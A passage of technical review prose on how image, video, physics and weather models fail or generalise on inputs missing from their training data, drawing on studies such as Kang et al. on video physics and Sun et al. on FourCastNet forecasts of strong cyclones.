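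A classifier's confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the class scores grow without limit. For almost every input, the probability the network assigns to one class then approaches 1.

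Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It also depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities for distant inputs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) traces the excess confidence to using a single setting of the parameters, and reduces it by averaging over many plausible settings. Equal probabilities would warn the user, but *Learning and the Unknown* argues that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a model, so rejecting low-confidence answers is not enough.

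Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in use is also in the training set. In open-set recognition, new classes appear in use, and the classifier must identify the known ones and reject the rest. Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, however far it lies from any training photograph, so a raccoon becomes a dog. They measure this fault by the open-space risk,

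R_O = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog"),

where open space is the part of the feature space far from any known example. Both volumes lie inside a large ball around the training data, since they would otherwise be infinite. For a flat boundary the ratio is close to 1, because most of the dog side is empty.

A classifier that accepted only exact copies of its training images would have no open-space risk, but it would reject every new image of a dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the open-space risk plus a multiple of the training error. The right balance is hard to choose when recording conditions change, because a new detector can shift the images of every familiar defect far from the training images. A cautious classifier would then reject defects it could have identified.

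Users can give a model trained on captioned web images any class names they like, but the model still picks the best match among those names. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that these models remain vulnerable to unknown classes. A model that writes its answer freely is not restricted to a list, but its answer may still be wrong. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 openly available models for the common names of organisms in photographs. On average, the models were right 64.5% of the time when given four options and 3.9% of the time when given none. The test did not include proprietary models, models with more than 38 billion parameters, or step-by-step reasoning.

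### Classes that a sample leaves out

The training set itself contains some evidence of how often unknown classes will turn up. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of all classes absent from a sample, is

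M ≈ N₁/n,

where N₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once and n is the number of images. If 40 classes appear once among 10,000 images, the estimate is 0.4%. A survey of ten million images would then contain about 40,000 images of types that the training set lacks.

This works because exactly 40 of the 10,000 images each have a class that appears in none of the other 9,999. The next image should therefore have about a 40 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a new class.

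*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n. With 10,000 images, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. Errors that large arise when around 40% of the images are the only one of their class. But in the example, if 20 classes appear exactly twice, the standard error is only about √(40 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points, so the survey would probably contain between 31,000 and 49,000 images of unseen types.

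The estimate is less useful for extremely rare objects, which scientists often most want to find. A type that makes up one image in a million has a 99% chance of being absent from the 10,000 images, yet it would appear about ten times in the survey. The estimate is zero if every class in the sample appears at least twice, although rare types missing from the sample may still exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate the missing mass consistently without assumptions about the distribution.

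All of this requires the training set to be a random sample from the same distribution as the survey. Many training sets don't meet this condition. For example, if a curator collects 500 images of each of 20 classes, no class appears only once, so the formula gives zero no matter how many other classes exist.

A new instrument can make the estimate fail in a more basic way. Suppose the old detector does not register light atoms, so a light atom lodged between two columns leaves no trace in the 10,000 images and adds nothing to the 40 types that appeared only once. If the new detector reveals such atoms in 5% of images, at least 5% of the survey shows an unseen type, while the estimate is still 0.4%. No count based on the old images could have predicted this, because the new type had no chance of appearing in them.

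### Combinations of known conditions

Even if every class is known, the conditions in which it appears may not be. If a micrograph depends on six factors (the material, its thickness, its tilt, the beam energy, the dose and the type of defect) and each has ten possible values, there are a million possible combinations. A seventh such factor would make it ten million. A training set of 10,000 images covers at most 1% of the million combinations.

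Even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, has gaps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in the collection and found that most possible pairs never do. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared several training collections with two standard test sets of captioned photographs. Depending on the collection, between 17% and 44% of the test captions named objects that never all appeared together in training, although each had appeared separately.

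How much these gaps matter depends on how many factors interact. If the 10,000 micrographs are a random sample of the million cases, each pair of values, such as one material with one defect, appears about 100 times, and each set of three appears about 10 times. Each set of four appears once on average, and about 37% of these sets do not appear at all. So if the factors affect the image at most three at a time, the training set contains examples of almost every interaction, but if all six interact differently in each case, it contains only 1% of the interactions the network must learn.

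### Returns on data for rare concepts

One or two examples of a phenomenon may not be enough to learn it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied this in 34 models trained on collections of 3 million to 400 million image–text pairs. Ten were CLIP models, which match images with text, and the others generated images. For 4,029 concepts, they counted how often each appeared in the training data and measured how well the models handled it. Performance followed roughly

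performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(count),

so each tenfold increase in examples brought the same gain, b. If b were 10 percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many examples. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. On a test of 290 of the rarest, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday categories, although larger models were narrowing the gap.

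This was a comparison between concepts, and rare ones such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird may also be harder to tell from their relatives. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, changed the amount of data directly. They trained models on 10 billion or 100 billion image–text pairs with the same amount of computing. The models did not differ significantly on standard tests, but accuracy in identifying where in the world a photograph of household life came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the larger dataset. The extra data evidently helped with things uncommon on the web. It did little for one medical task, classifying bowel tissue from ten examples per class, where the largest model's error rate went from 26.2% to 25.9%.

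Changing how training data is sampled can improve a model more than adding data. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same logarithmic trend, but a model trained more often on rare concepts did better on them than a model that processed twice as many images. Accuracy was also low for some common classes, so frequency is not the only influence.

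The same pattern appears in biological images. Rayeed and colleagues divided groups of organisms into thirds by how many images each group had in a large catalogue. Average accuracy was 49.7% for the common third, 34.2% for the middle third and 19.0% for the rare third. They attribute this to a lack of training images of rare species. That is plausible, but the catalogue is only a stand-in for most of the models' training data, which they could not count. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In one family, going from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters added 18.7 points for identifying an organism's class (mammal or insect, for example) but only 6.5 for identifying its scientific name. In another family, the larger model did worse on the class but 4.2 points better on the name.

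Earlier training on related objects may reduce the drop in accuracy on rare categories. In *StreetTree* (2026), a network pretrained on many kinds of organism correctly identified 30.3% of images of frequent tree species and 20.6% of images of rare ones, a loss of about a third. A standard network's accuracy fell from 17.2% to 5.1%, a loss of 70%. The first network's earlier training may have included some of the rare species, so this is only weak evidence that training on other plants helped it identify them.

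A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on rare classes when the images change. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) reports 99.40% accuracy on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, but more than half the images in that collection belong to one class. On very different images, the same approach failed on the rare classes.

### Shared laws and parts

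A model may still succeed on some cases its training set lacks. Phenomena share laws and components, so a training set may need to cover only the factors that produce the images, not every combination of them.

The saving can be enormous. Suppose a network represents each micrograph by a list of numbers, and that this list is the sum of one list for the material and one for the defect. Three cases then predict a fourth:

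(dopant in B) = (dopant in A) + (vacancy in B) − (vacancy in A),

where A and B are two materials. Uselis and colleagues proved that, if the component lists are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a classifier that is right about all the others. For ten materials and ten defects, that is 20 cases out of 100. If all six factors in the earlier example added up in this way, 55 well-chosen cases would determine the representation of all one million. The proof takes the additive structure for granted, however, and the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained came close to it only after seeing most of the combinations.

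Networks trained on web images seem to reuse parts in new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP models could find the photograph that matched a caption, and the models did about as well when the objects had never appeared together in training as when they had. The geometric mean of the objects' separate training counts predicted success. By that measure, a caption pairing an object seen a million times with one seen 100 times is as hard as a caption pairing two objects seen 10,000 times each, so one rare object lowers the predicted success even when the other is common. But the test only required the right photograph to be among the top ten results, and a model could achieve that by recognising each object without representing how the objects were related.

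Qu and Xie (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generating 200,000 images that each paired a familiar object with something else. They ranked the pairs by pointwise mutual information, log[p(a, b)/(p(a)·p(b))], which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. This separates unusual pairings from rare words. CLIP's accuracy in naming the object was 14 percentage points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairings than for the most usual 5%. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model they tried and 13.4 for the largest. Part of the gap might arise because image generators draw odd pairings less well, but pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into real photographs also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points. Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy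 falls on new combinations but does not collapse.

Reuse also depends on whether a part looks the same in different settings. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives colour as the easy case. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so models can handle colours that an object rarely has. But scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one help little with the other.

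The argument from shared parts is therefore strongest for new combinations. A network that has learned vacancies and dopants separately could recognise a vacancy beside a dopant, as long as it can report both and the pair looks roughly like the two defects side by side. But if the surrounding atoms shift in response to the pair, the image contains a feature that neither defect produces alone.

To predict at magnitudes outside its training range, a model needs a law that still holds there and a form that can express it, like the linear fit in logarithms that worked for the distant planets. But a law may hold only up to a point. A metal's stiffness predicts how far it will bend under a heavier load only until the metal yields, and images taken under light loads may not show at what load that happens.

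A model can sometimes place a new kind of object in a broader category by recognising parts it shares with known kinds. In *InfoTaxa* (2026), a classifier predicted the family and genus of species left out of its training, and did so better from images than from DNA. In *BioCAP* (2025), training with written descriptions of body form improved the identification of species the model had never seen. The new species in both studies had body plans similar to those of known species, and a grain boundary is likewise made of familiar atoms. But if a discovery involves a component or a law with no counterpart in the training images, knowing the familiar parts is not enough to interpret it, and no one can tell from those images in advance which discoveries will be of this kind.

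## Experiments in simulated worlds whose laws are known

In a simulated world, the experimenter writes the law behind every image and chooses which cases the network trains on, so they can know exactly what the training set lacks. They can also calculate the right answer for every other case. The labels contain no human error, and the test cases can differ from the training cases in a single respect, such as speed. With real images, a failure on a new phenomenon might come from the phenomenon, the instrument or a wrong label, and it is often hard to tell which.

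Simulation also lets researchers know everything a network has learned from, provided they train it from scratch on simulated images. If a network has already been trained on web data, its training set may have included a supposedly new test case.

### Moving balls at untrained speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether networks that generate video can learn laws of motion from videos alone. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without loss of energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The networks received the first three of each video's 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. They had between 22 million and 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each motion.

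In the training videos, the balls had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 units and speeds between 1 and 4 units per second. Some test videos stayed within these ranges. Others had smaller or larger balls, speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, or both. To score a generated video, a program located each ball in every frame, calculated its velocity, and averaged the absolute difference from the true velocity. Locating the balls is slightly imprecise, so even a perfect video of uniform motion has an error of about 0.010.

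For uniform motion, the 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 within the trained ranges, which is almost the lowest possible. Outside them its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. A very simple rule, moving the ball as far in each new frame as in the previous one, would be right at any speed.

More data and larger networks did not solve the problem. A network with 90 million parameters had an out-of-range error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A network with 456 million parameters did no better on the largest dataset. Errors for collisions and falling balls were also at least roughly ten times larger outside the trained ranges than inside. The networks worked on compressed videos, but compression did not cause the errors. Compressing and restoring a correct video of uniform motion raised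 its error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. In the collision task, Kang and colleagues also gave the network the initial sizes and speeds as numbers or as text. Neither helped, and the text made out-of-range errors considerably larger.

Adcock and colleagues found the opposite trend, with errors outside the training range continuing to fall as the training set grew. Most of their networks received physical quantities directly, while the video networks had to extract them from pixels and then draw the result. That difference may matter, but no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same problem under the same conditions.

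The video networks did better when the missing speeds lay between trained ones. A network trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball towards one of those ranges. With a narrower gap, the network was right for most of the missing speeds. Training on some speeds inside the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos.

For collisions, Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of combinations of the two balls' initial speeds from the training data. Errors stayed close to the in-range level when trained speeds surrounded the missing block, but were large for speeds outside the convex hull of the training set. The hull was a useful guide to error here because Kang and colleagues drew it in the few physical quantities that determine the outcome. A convex hull drawn in pixel space excludes almost every ordinary test image.

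### Copying the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the most similar training case instead of applying a general rule. In one test, they trained networks on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested them on slower balls. A network trained only on balls moving to the right made the slow balls go too fast. When the training set also included mirror images, some slow balls started out moving right and then reversed direction.

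For a ball moving right at speed 1, the training ball nearest in velocity also moves right. Its velocity differs by 1.5, while that of the slowest training ball moving left differs by 3.5. If the network did match the ball to a mirrored video, it must have relied on some other similarity between the images.

Another set of experiments put two properties of an object in conflict. In one, every ball in the training set was red and every square was blue. When the network received a red square, it turned the square into a ball immediately after the third frame, and it turned blue balls into squares. There were no exceptions in 1,400 tests. In similar tests of other pairs, the network tended to keep whichever property came earlier in the order colour, size, velocity, shape, and to change the other to fit the training set. The order was the same when Kang and colleagues used a different compression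 network.

They suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Changing an object's colour alters nearly all its pixels, while turning a square into a ball alters only the corners. To test this, they trained a network on blue balls and red rings, since turning a ring into a ball means filling in its centre. Colour no longer always took priority, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The order therefore probably depends on the objects.

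These results show that the networks use shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence that the networks copy training videos. In the colour experiment's training set, shapes never changed during a video and red objects were always balls. When given a red square, the network has to break one of these regularities. A physicist would know that the first is a law and the second an accident of the training set, but the videos support both equally well. The network might be retrieving particular videos, or it might have learned the general but false rule that red objects are balls. Either would lead it to turn the unfamiliar red square into a familiar red ball, and the resulting frames may look normal.

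### New combinations of objects

Kang and colleagues found much better results for new combinations of objects. They used a simulator in which objects fall, collide, roll and tip over. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as a bar, a jar or a standing stick, giving 70 possible sets. They trained a 456-million-parameter network on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept ten sets for testing. Ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed the laws of physics.

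| Sets of objects in training | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The network did well on new videos of the same six sets but did not generalise to other sets, even though the six included every possible pair of object types. Those six sets might have been enough if objects affected one another only in pairs and the network had learned each interaction separately. It apparently learned much about how particular groups of objects behave together, and needed many different groups before it could treat the objects separately.

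The number of videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of sets, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. But variety is the more likely cause, because all three networks trained for the same number of steps and did about equally well on familiar sets. The improvement from 67% to 18% is more certain than the one from 18% to 10%, because with 100 test videos the 10% figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Network size also mattered. A 90-million-parameter network trained on all 60 sets produced implausible videos of new sets 24% of the time.

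When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the pixels did not show whether it would fit through, and the network sometimes generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome. A simpler experiment produced more obvious failures. Its training set showed objects bouncing off a wall but never a red ball doing so. When a red ball collided with another ball near the wall, the red ball sometimes vanished.

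### Pretrained and newer video models

Networks trained only on coloured shapes might lack general knowledge of motion that a model could learn from ordinary videos. To test this, Kang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available model already trained on a large collection of videos, and trained it further on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 within the trained ranges and 0.908 outside them, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for the 90-million-parameter network trained from scratch. Earlier training on real videos therefore did not help here, but this was only one model, and the extra training on a narrow set of speeds may have displaced some of what it had learned.

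A more recent experiment had a more favourable result. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which a shaking support makes an object swing, with the object's position measured in millimetres. The video model trains only to predict pixels, and its loss includes no physical law. It counts as having learned a law if the motion it generates obeys that law in unseen cases. By this standard, the model learned a higher-order law, one that goes beyond the simple approximation for small swings.

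A model can get a high overall score without having learned the exact law. The force that returns a pendulum to its lowest point is proportional to the sine of its angle, which for small swings is nearly proportional to the angle. At 10 degrees the sine and the angle in radians differ by about 0.5%, so a model that treats them as equal can still match nearly all the visible motion of small swings.

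The same model failed to produce the swing when it started from a single frame, perhaps partly because one frame shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving. The positive result contradicts Kang and colleagues only if the unseen cases lie outside the trained range, since their networks were also accurate on unseen cases within it.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether a model could learn to do so from video alone, or would also need to act on its surroundings or be given explicit physics. A model can make accurate predictions without enforcing a law, so scientific users mainly need to know how far its accuracy extends.

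### When the training data leave part of a law undetermined

The video networks might have failed because their mathematical form did not suit the laws of motion. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, show that a model of the right form can fail too. They used the Poisson equation in one dimension,

−k·u″(x) = f(x), with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

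This equation describes, for example, the displacement u at each point of a stretched string with fixed ends and tension k under a load f. On a grid of 22 points, the load and the displacement become lists of 22 numbers, and multiplying the load by a fixed matrix A gives the displacement, u = Af. The simplest model learns a matrix W, the same size as A, from examples of loads and displacements.

Queiruga and colleagues proved that training leads to

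W = A·P + W₀·(I − P),

where W₀ is the matrix before training and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every load unchanged. P is a projection: it keeps the part of a load that some combination of training loads can reproduce, and removes the rest. The model is therefore exactly right about combinations of training loads. For everything else, it still gives the answers it gave before training.

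Suppose the string has only two points, and every training load pushes both down equally. The model learns the response to such loads perfectly. If a new load pushes one point down and the other up by the same amount, the model's output depends only on W₀, no matter how many training examples there were.

The same happens on the full grid. If all the training loads are cubic polynomials, they are combinations of four shapes (1, x, x² and x³), so the data determine the response in 4 of the 22 independent directions but not in the other 18. This model satisfies one of Rowan's two conditions, since it has the right form, but not the other, since the data do not determine its parameters. It handles new magnitudes, because doubling the load doubles the displacement in both the model and the string, and it also handles new combinations of trained shapes. It fails on load shapes that are not combinations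 of the training loads.

To see whether other models behave similarly, Queiruga and colleagues built 25 datasets from polynomials, sines, cosines and piecewise-linear functions. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other 24, where errors could be more than 100 million times the training errors. The linear model behaved as the theorem predicts. A shallow neural network generally did well only on the dataset it was trained on, and failed even on combinations of its training loads. Two types of network designed for differential equations had error patterns broadly similar to the linear model's.

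Noise in the training data raised the lowest errors from about 10^−20 to about 10^−9, but the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar loads remained.

Training on random piecewise-linear loads gave much better results. These loads can change independently at every grid point, so their combinations include every possible load on the grid, and the linear model recovered the true matrix. A well-designed training set can thus cover an unlimited range of cases when the law is linear and the experimenter can apply any load, but astronomers do not have this control over what their telescopes record.

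More varied data can even increase the error if the model is slightly wrong. Queiruga and colleagues also estimated k by inserting the measured displacements into the Poisson equation, using differences between neighbouring grid points to approximate u″. The approximation is exact for simple loads but not for more complicated ones, and the fitted k shifts to compensate. For quadratic loads on their grid, the formula gives an error of about 0.1%. The bias grew with the degree of the polynomials in the training data, and more examples or noise-free data would not remove it.

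### New microscope settings and new flow regimes

The simulated micrographs of Rangel DaCosta and Scott are closer to real scientific images. Their networks outlined nanoparticles, and two numbers predicted much of the decline in performance on new lens settings:

ε = ∫|T|² / ∫|E|² and σ = ∫|T|·|T′| / ∫|T|².

T describes how strongly the training settings transfer detail at each scale from the specimen to the image, and T′ describes the same for the new settings. E is the upper limit on this transfer set by variations in the electrons' energy. So ε measures how much of the possible information reaches the image, and σ measures how much the training and new settings overlap in the details they transfer. Networks did about as well on new settings as on their training settings when σ was near 1 and ε was similar. They did worst when σ was low or when the new settings transferred much less information.

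Networks trained at one distance from focus did almost as well at the same distance on the other side of focus, even though moving the lens there can make bright features dark and dark ones bright. The lens transfers similar details at both settings. Networks trained at the focus setting with the least contrast usually did better on other settings than on the one they were trained on, because their training images were the hardest to interpret.

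The two numbers were much less useful when the particles themselves changed, even after Rangel DaCosta and Scott weighted the formulas by the details that each crystal structure produces. They also tried a general statistical measure of the difference between two sets of images. It was moderately related to how much performance changed, but could not predict whether it would improve or decline.

In fluid flow, even a change in the coefficients of one equation can produce behaviour unlike anything in training. Mu and Dai (2026), in *Skillful or not the prediction of AI model depends on the enoughness*, studied this with the Burgers equation, a simplified model of flow. One standard form is

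∂u/∂t + a·u·∂u/∂x = ν·∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the velocity. The term with a makes fast fluid catch up with slow fluid and form steep fronts, while the term with ν smooths them out. Mu and Dai varied the strengths of these two effects to create 600 regimes. Models trained on some of the regimes predicted others well if they lay between the trained ones, but did much worse where the nonlinear behaviour was different.

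Mu and Dai suggest that weather models trained only on historical records may predict rare extremes poorly, and recommend adding physical simulations to the models' training sets. The Burgers equation leaves out most of what drives the weather, so experiments that remove storms from real records test this idea more directly.

### Supplying the equation for the new case

Networks can do far better on unfamiliar cases if they receive the governing equation. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, describe a method called NOVA that works in two stages. A network first trains briefly on solved examples, and its inner layers learn to compute useful patterns from the input. For each new problem, NOVA then discards the last layer's weights and calculates new ones. The output is a weighted sum of the patterns, so inserting it into the equation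 gives a condition on the weights at every grid point. NOVA chooses the weights θ that minimise

‖Aθ − b‖² + λ‖θ‖².

Here the matrix A and the list of numbers b express the equation, the starting state and the conditions at the edges, and λ penalises very large weights. This step needs no solved examples of the new problem.

Wei and colleagues first tested NOVA on two chemicals that spread and react. The training examples started from random patterns and the test examples from regular geometric shapes. NOVA's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while that of a standard network for differential equations rose from 0.0081 to 0.79. In a second problem, NOVA was trained on fluid channels with one to three inlets and tested on channels with four. Its error roughly doubled, to 0.095, but was still less than a fifth of that of a network that did not use the equation. For heat flow with new kinds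 of heat source, NOVA's errors were 32 to 173 times smaller than the comparison network's.

Most of this advantage comes from using the equation on the new problem. When Wei and colleagues trained the same network design on solved examples alone, its error on the new chemical patterns was 0.31, 67 times NOVA's. The choice of design mattered much less. NOVA selects its design from 200 candidates, and replacing that design with the candidate that best fitted the training data only doubled the error.

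Queiruga and colleagues also tested a network whose loss penalised violations of the Poisson equation, but it was still less accurate than NOVA on unfamiliar loads. That network applied the equation only to its training loads, while NOVA applies it to each new case. None of the comparison networks received the equation for the new case, so the results do not show that NOVA learned more physics from the same examples. NOVA is partly an equation solver that uses a network to supply good building blocks. It is useful when scientists know the law and want fast solutions, but it cannot reveal an unknown law, and a network that labels images of an unexplained object usually has no such equation.

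### Inferring the physics from a few snapshots

Some researchers hope that one large model can work out the governing physics by itself. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, built such a model, called GPhyT, with up to 385 million parameters. It trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations of moving liquids, gases and heat. GPhyT receives four successive snapshots and no equation. It estimates how fast each quantity is changing at every point, and calculates the next snapshot from

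next state = current state + time step × rate of change.

Repeating the network's one-step prediction gives a longer one. The training data mixed very different physical scales and time steps, so the network had to infer both from the snapshots. On familiar systems, its median one-step error was about a seventh of the next-best network's.

Wiesner and colleagues then tested GPhyT on four kinds of simulation it had not trained on. They list the equations and conditions, so readers can judge how new these simulations were.

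| Test | Related training data | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Gas with shock waves and open edges | Same equations, with edges that wrap around | The edges |
| Liquid flowing past obstacles, with open edges | Same equations, with other types of edge | The edges |
| Supersonic gas hitting a cylinder | Same equations and shock waves, plus obstacles in slower flows | A shock wave meeting an obstacle |
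| Hot gas sliding over cold gas | Closely related gas equations, plus sliding layers of liquid | Heat loss by radiation |

The supersonic flow is essentially a new combination, because GPhyT had trained on both of its main elements separately. The last test comes closest to a new kind of phenomenon, but its equations differ from familiar ones mainly by one term, which removes energy at a rate proportional to the energy present. None of the tests involved an unfamiliar branch of physics such as elasticity or optics.

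Over all 24 steps of these tests, GPhyT was the only network whose typical error stayed below that of a blank prediction, which gives every point the image's average value. That is a low standard. Errors on the last two systems were considerably higher than on familiar ones from the start, and Wiesner and colleagues say that no network they tested could replace a numerical solver. GPhyT's results are thus good evidence that varied training helps with related systems, but only weak evidence that it lets a network infer new laws.

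The snapshots contain useful information about the dynamics. On familiar systems, errors were highest when the network received only one snapshot, and adding a second gave the largest improvement. The second snapshot makes it possible to estimate how fast things are changing. A network could use this to continue the current trend without identifying the law behind it.

### From simulated images to real ones

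A simulation contains only phenomena that its author knew how to program. Radiative cooling was missing from GPhyT's training data, but its equations were known, so researchers could calculate the right answer and measure the model's error. Nobody can do this for a phenomenon that science has not yet explained. Simulations can show how networks respond to phenomena missing from their training data, but not how often such phenomena will occur in nature or how much they will differ from the training data.

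Researchers also choose which properties to change, and they usually change only a few at once. In the videos of a single ball, only the ball's size and speed could vary. Rangel DaCosta and Scott kept the electron dose fixed and left out the response of the detector. In real micrographs, the dose, detector, specimen thickness and atomic structure can all change together, and a user may not know which have changed.

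These simplifications could make networks look better or worse than they would on real images. Clean images remove many opportunities for error. But a training set in which every ball moves at 1 to 4 units per second does little to teach a network that speeds can fall outside that range, and a broader collection might. The task also matters, because a video network has to predict every pixel of future frames, while a classifier can ignore most of an image and still label it correctly.

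The failures with moving balls show that neither near-perfect accuracy within the training range, nor millions of examples, nor a larger network guarantees correct extrapolation. No result on real images can overturn that, but the failures do not show that every network will fail in the same way. The successes with new lens settings and new sets of objects show that networks can generalise beyond their training distribution, but the error rates apply only to those simulated worlds.

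## Weather models tested on extremes missing from their training data

Weather records allow a similar test on a real physical system. Researchers can remove every strong storm from decades of data, train a model on the rest, and compare its forecasts of strong storms with what happened. They can also wait for record-breaking weather and check which models forecast it.

These tests use events more extreme than any in the training data, such as a stronger cyclone or a hotter day, rather than new kinds of phenomena. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a weather model outputs a temperature for each place, so it can in principle correctly predict any heat wave.

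### The atmosphere as a stack of maps

An AI weather model receives the atmosphere as a stack of maps on one grid, with a map for each quantity and height, much as a colour photograph stacks a red, a green and a blue image. FourCastNet, one of the first such models, uses 20 maps with about a million points each. From the state of the atmosphere x(t), it computes the state six hours later,

x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ),

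where θ stands for the network's parameters. Feeding the output back in 20 times gives a five-day forecast. The network contains no equations of motion. A physical model solves those equations step by step, with approximations for processes smaller than its grid, such as individual clouds.

The label for each training example is the next state in the record, which is usually ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models generally get their starting conditions from physical models too, so the two approaches are not fully independent when they are compared.

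### Removing strong cyclones from the training set

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet 25 times, from five random starting points on each of five training sets. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, which falls as the storm strengthens.

The full training set covered 1979 to 2015. A second set left out every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three steps of the hurricane scale. A third set left out the same number of snapshots, chosen at random, but kept all the strong cyclones. Of the other two sets, one left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic.

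Sun and colleagues then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on strong cyclones had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

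The pattern was the same across the 20 storms. Without strong cyclones in training, the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa, about 8 hPa past the training limit, when it needed to go at least 18 hPa past. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the network weakened the storm towards the range seen in training, much as Kang and colleagues' video networks shifted untrained speeds towards trained ones. Networks that lost random snapshots instead did about as well as those with all the data, so the smaller training set did not cause these errors.

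Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and they forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well.

The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in deep storms outside the tropics, but these storms did not help the networks with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

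Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there. In the Western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full dataset on 3 of 13 storms. They did worse than those networks overall, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force towards a cyclone's centre roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

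g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V,

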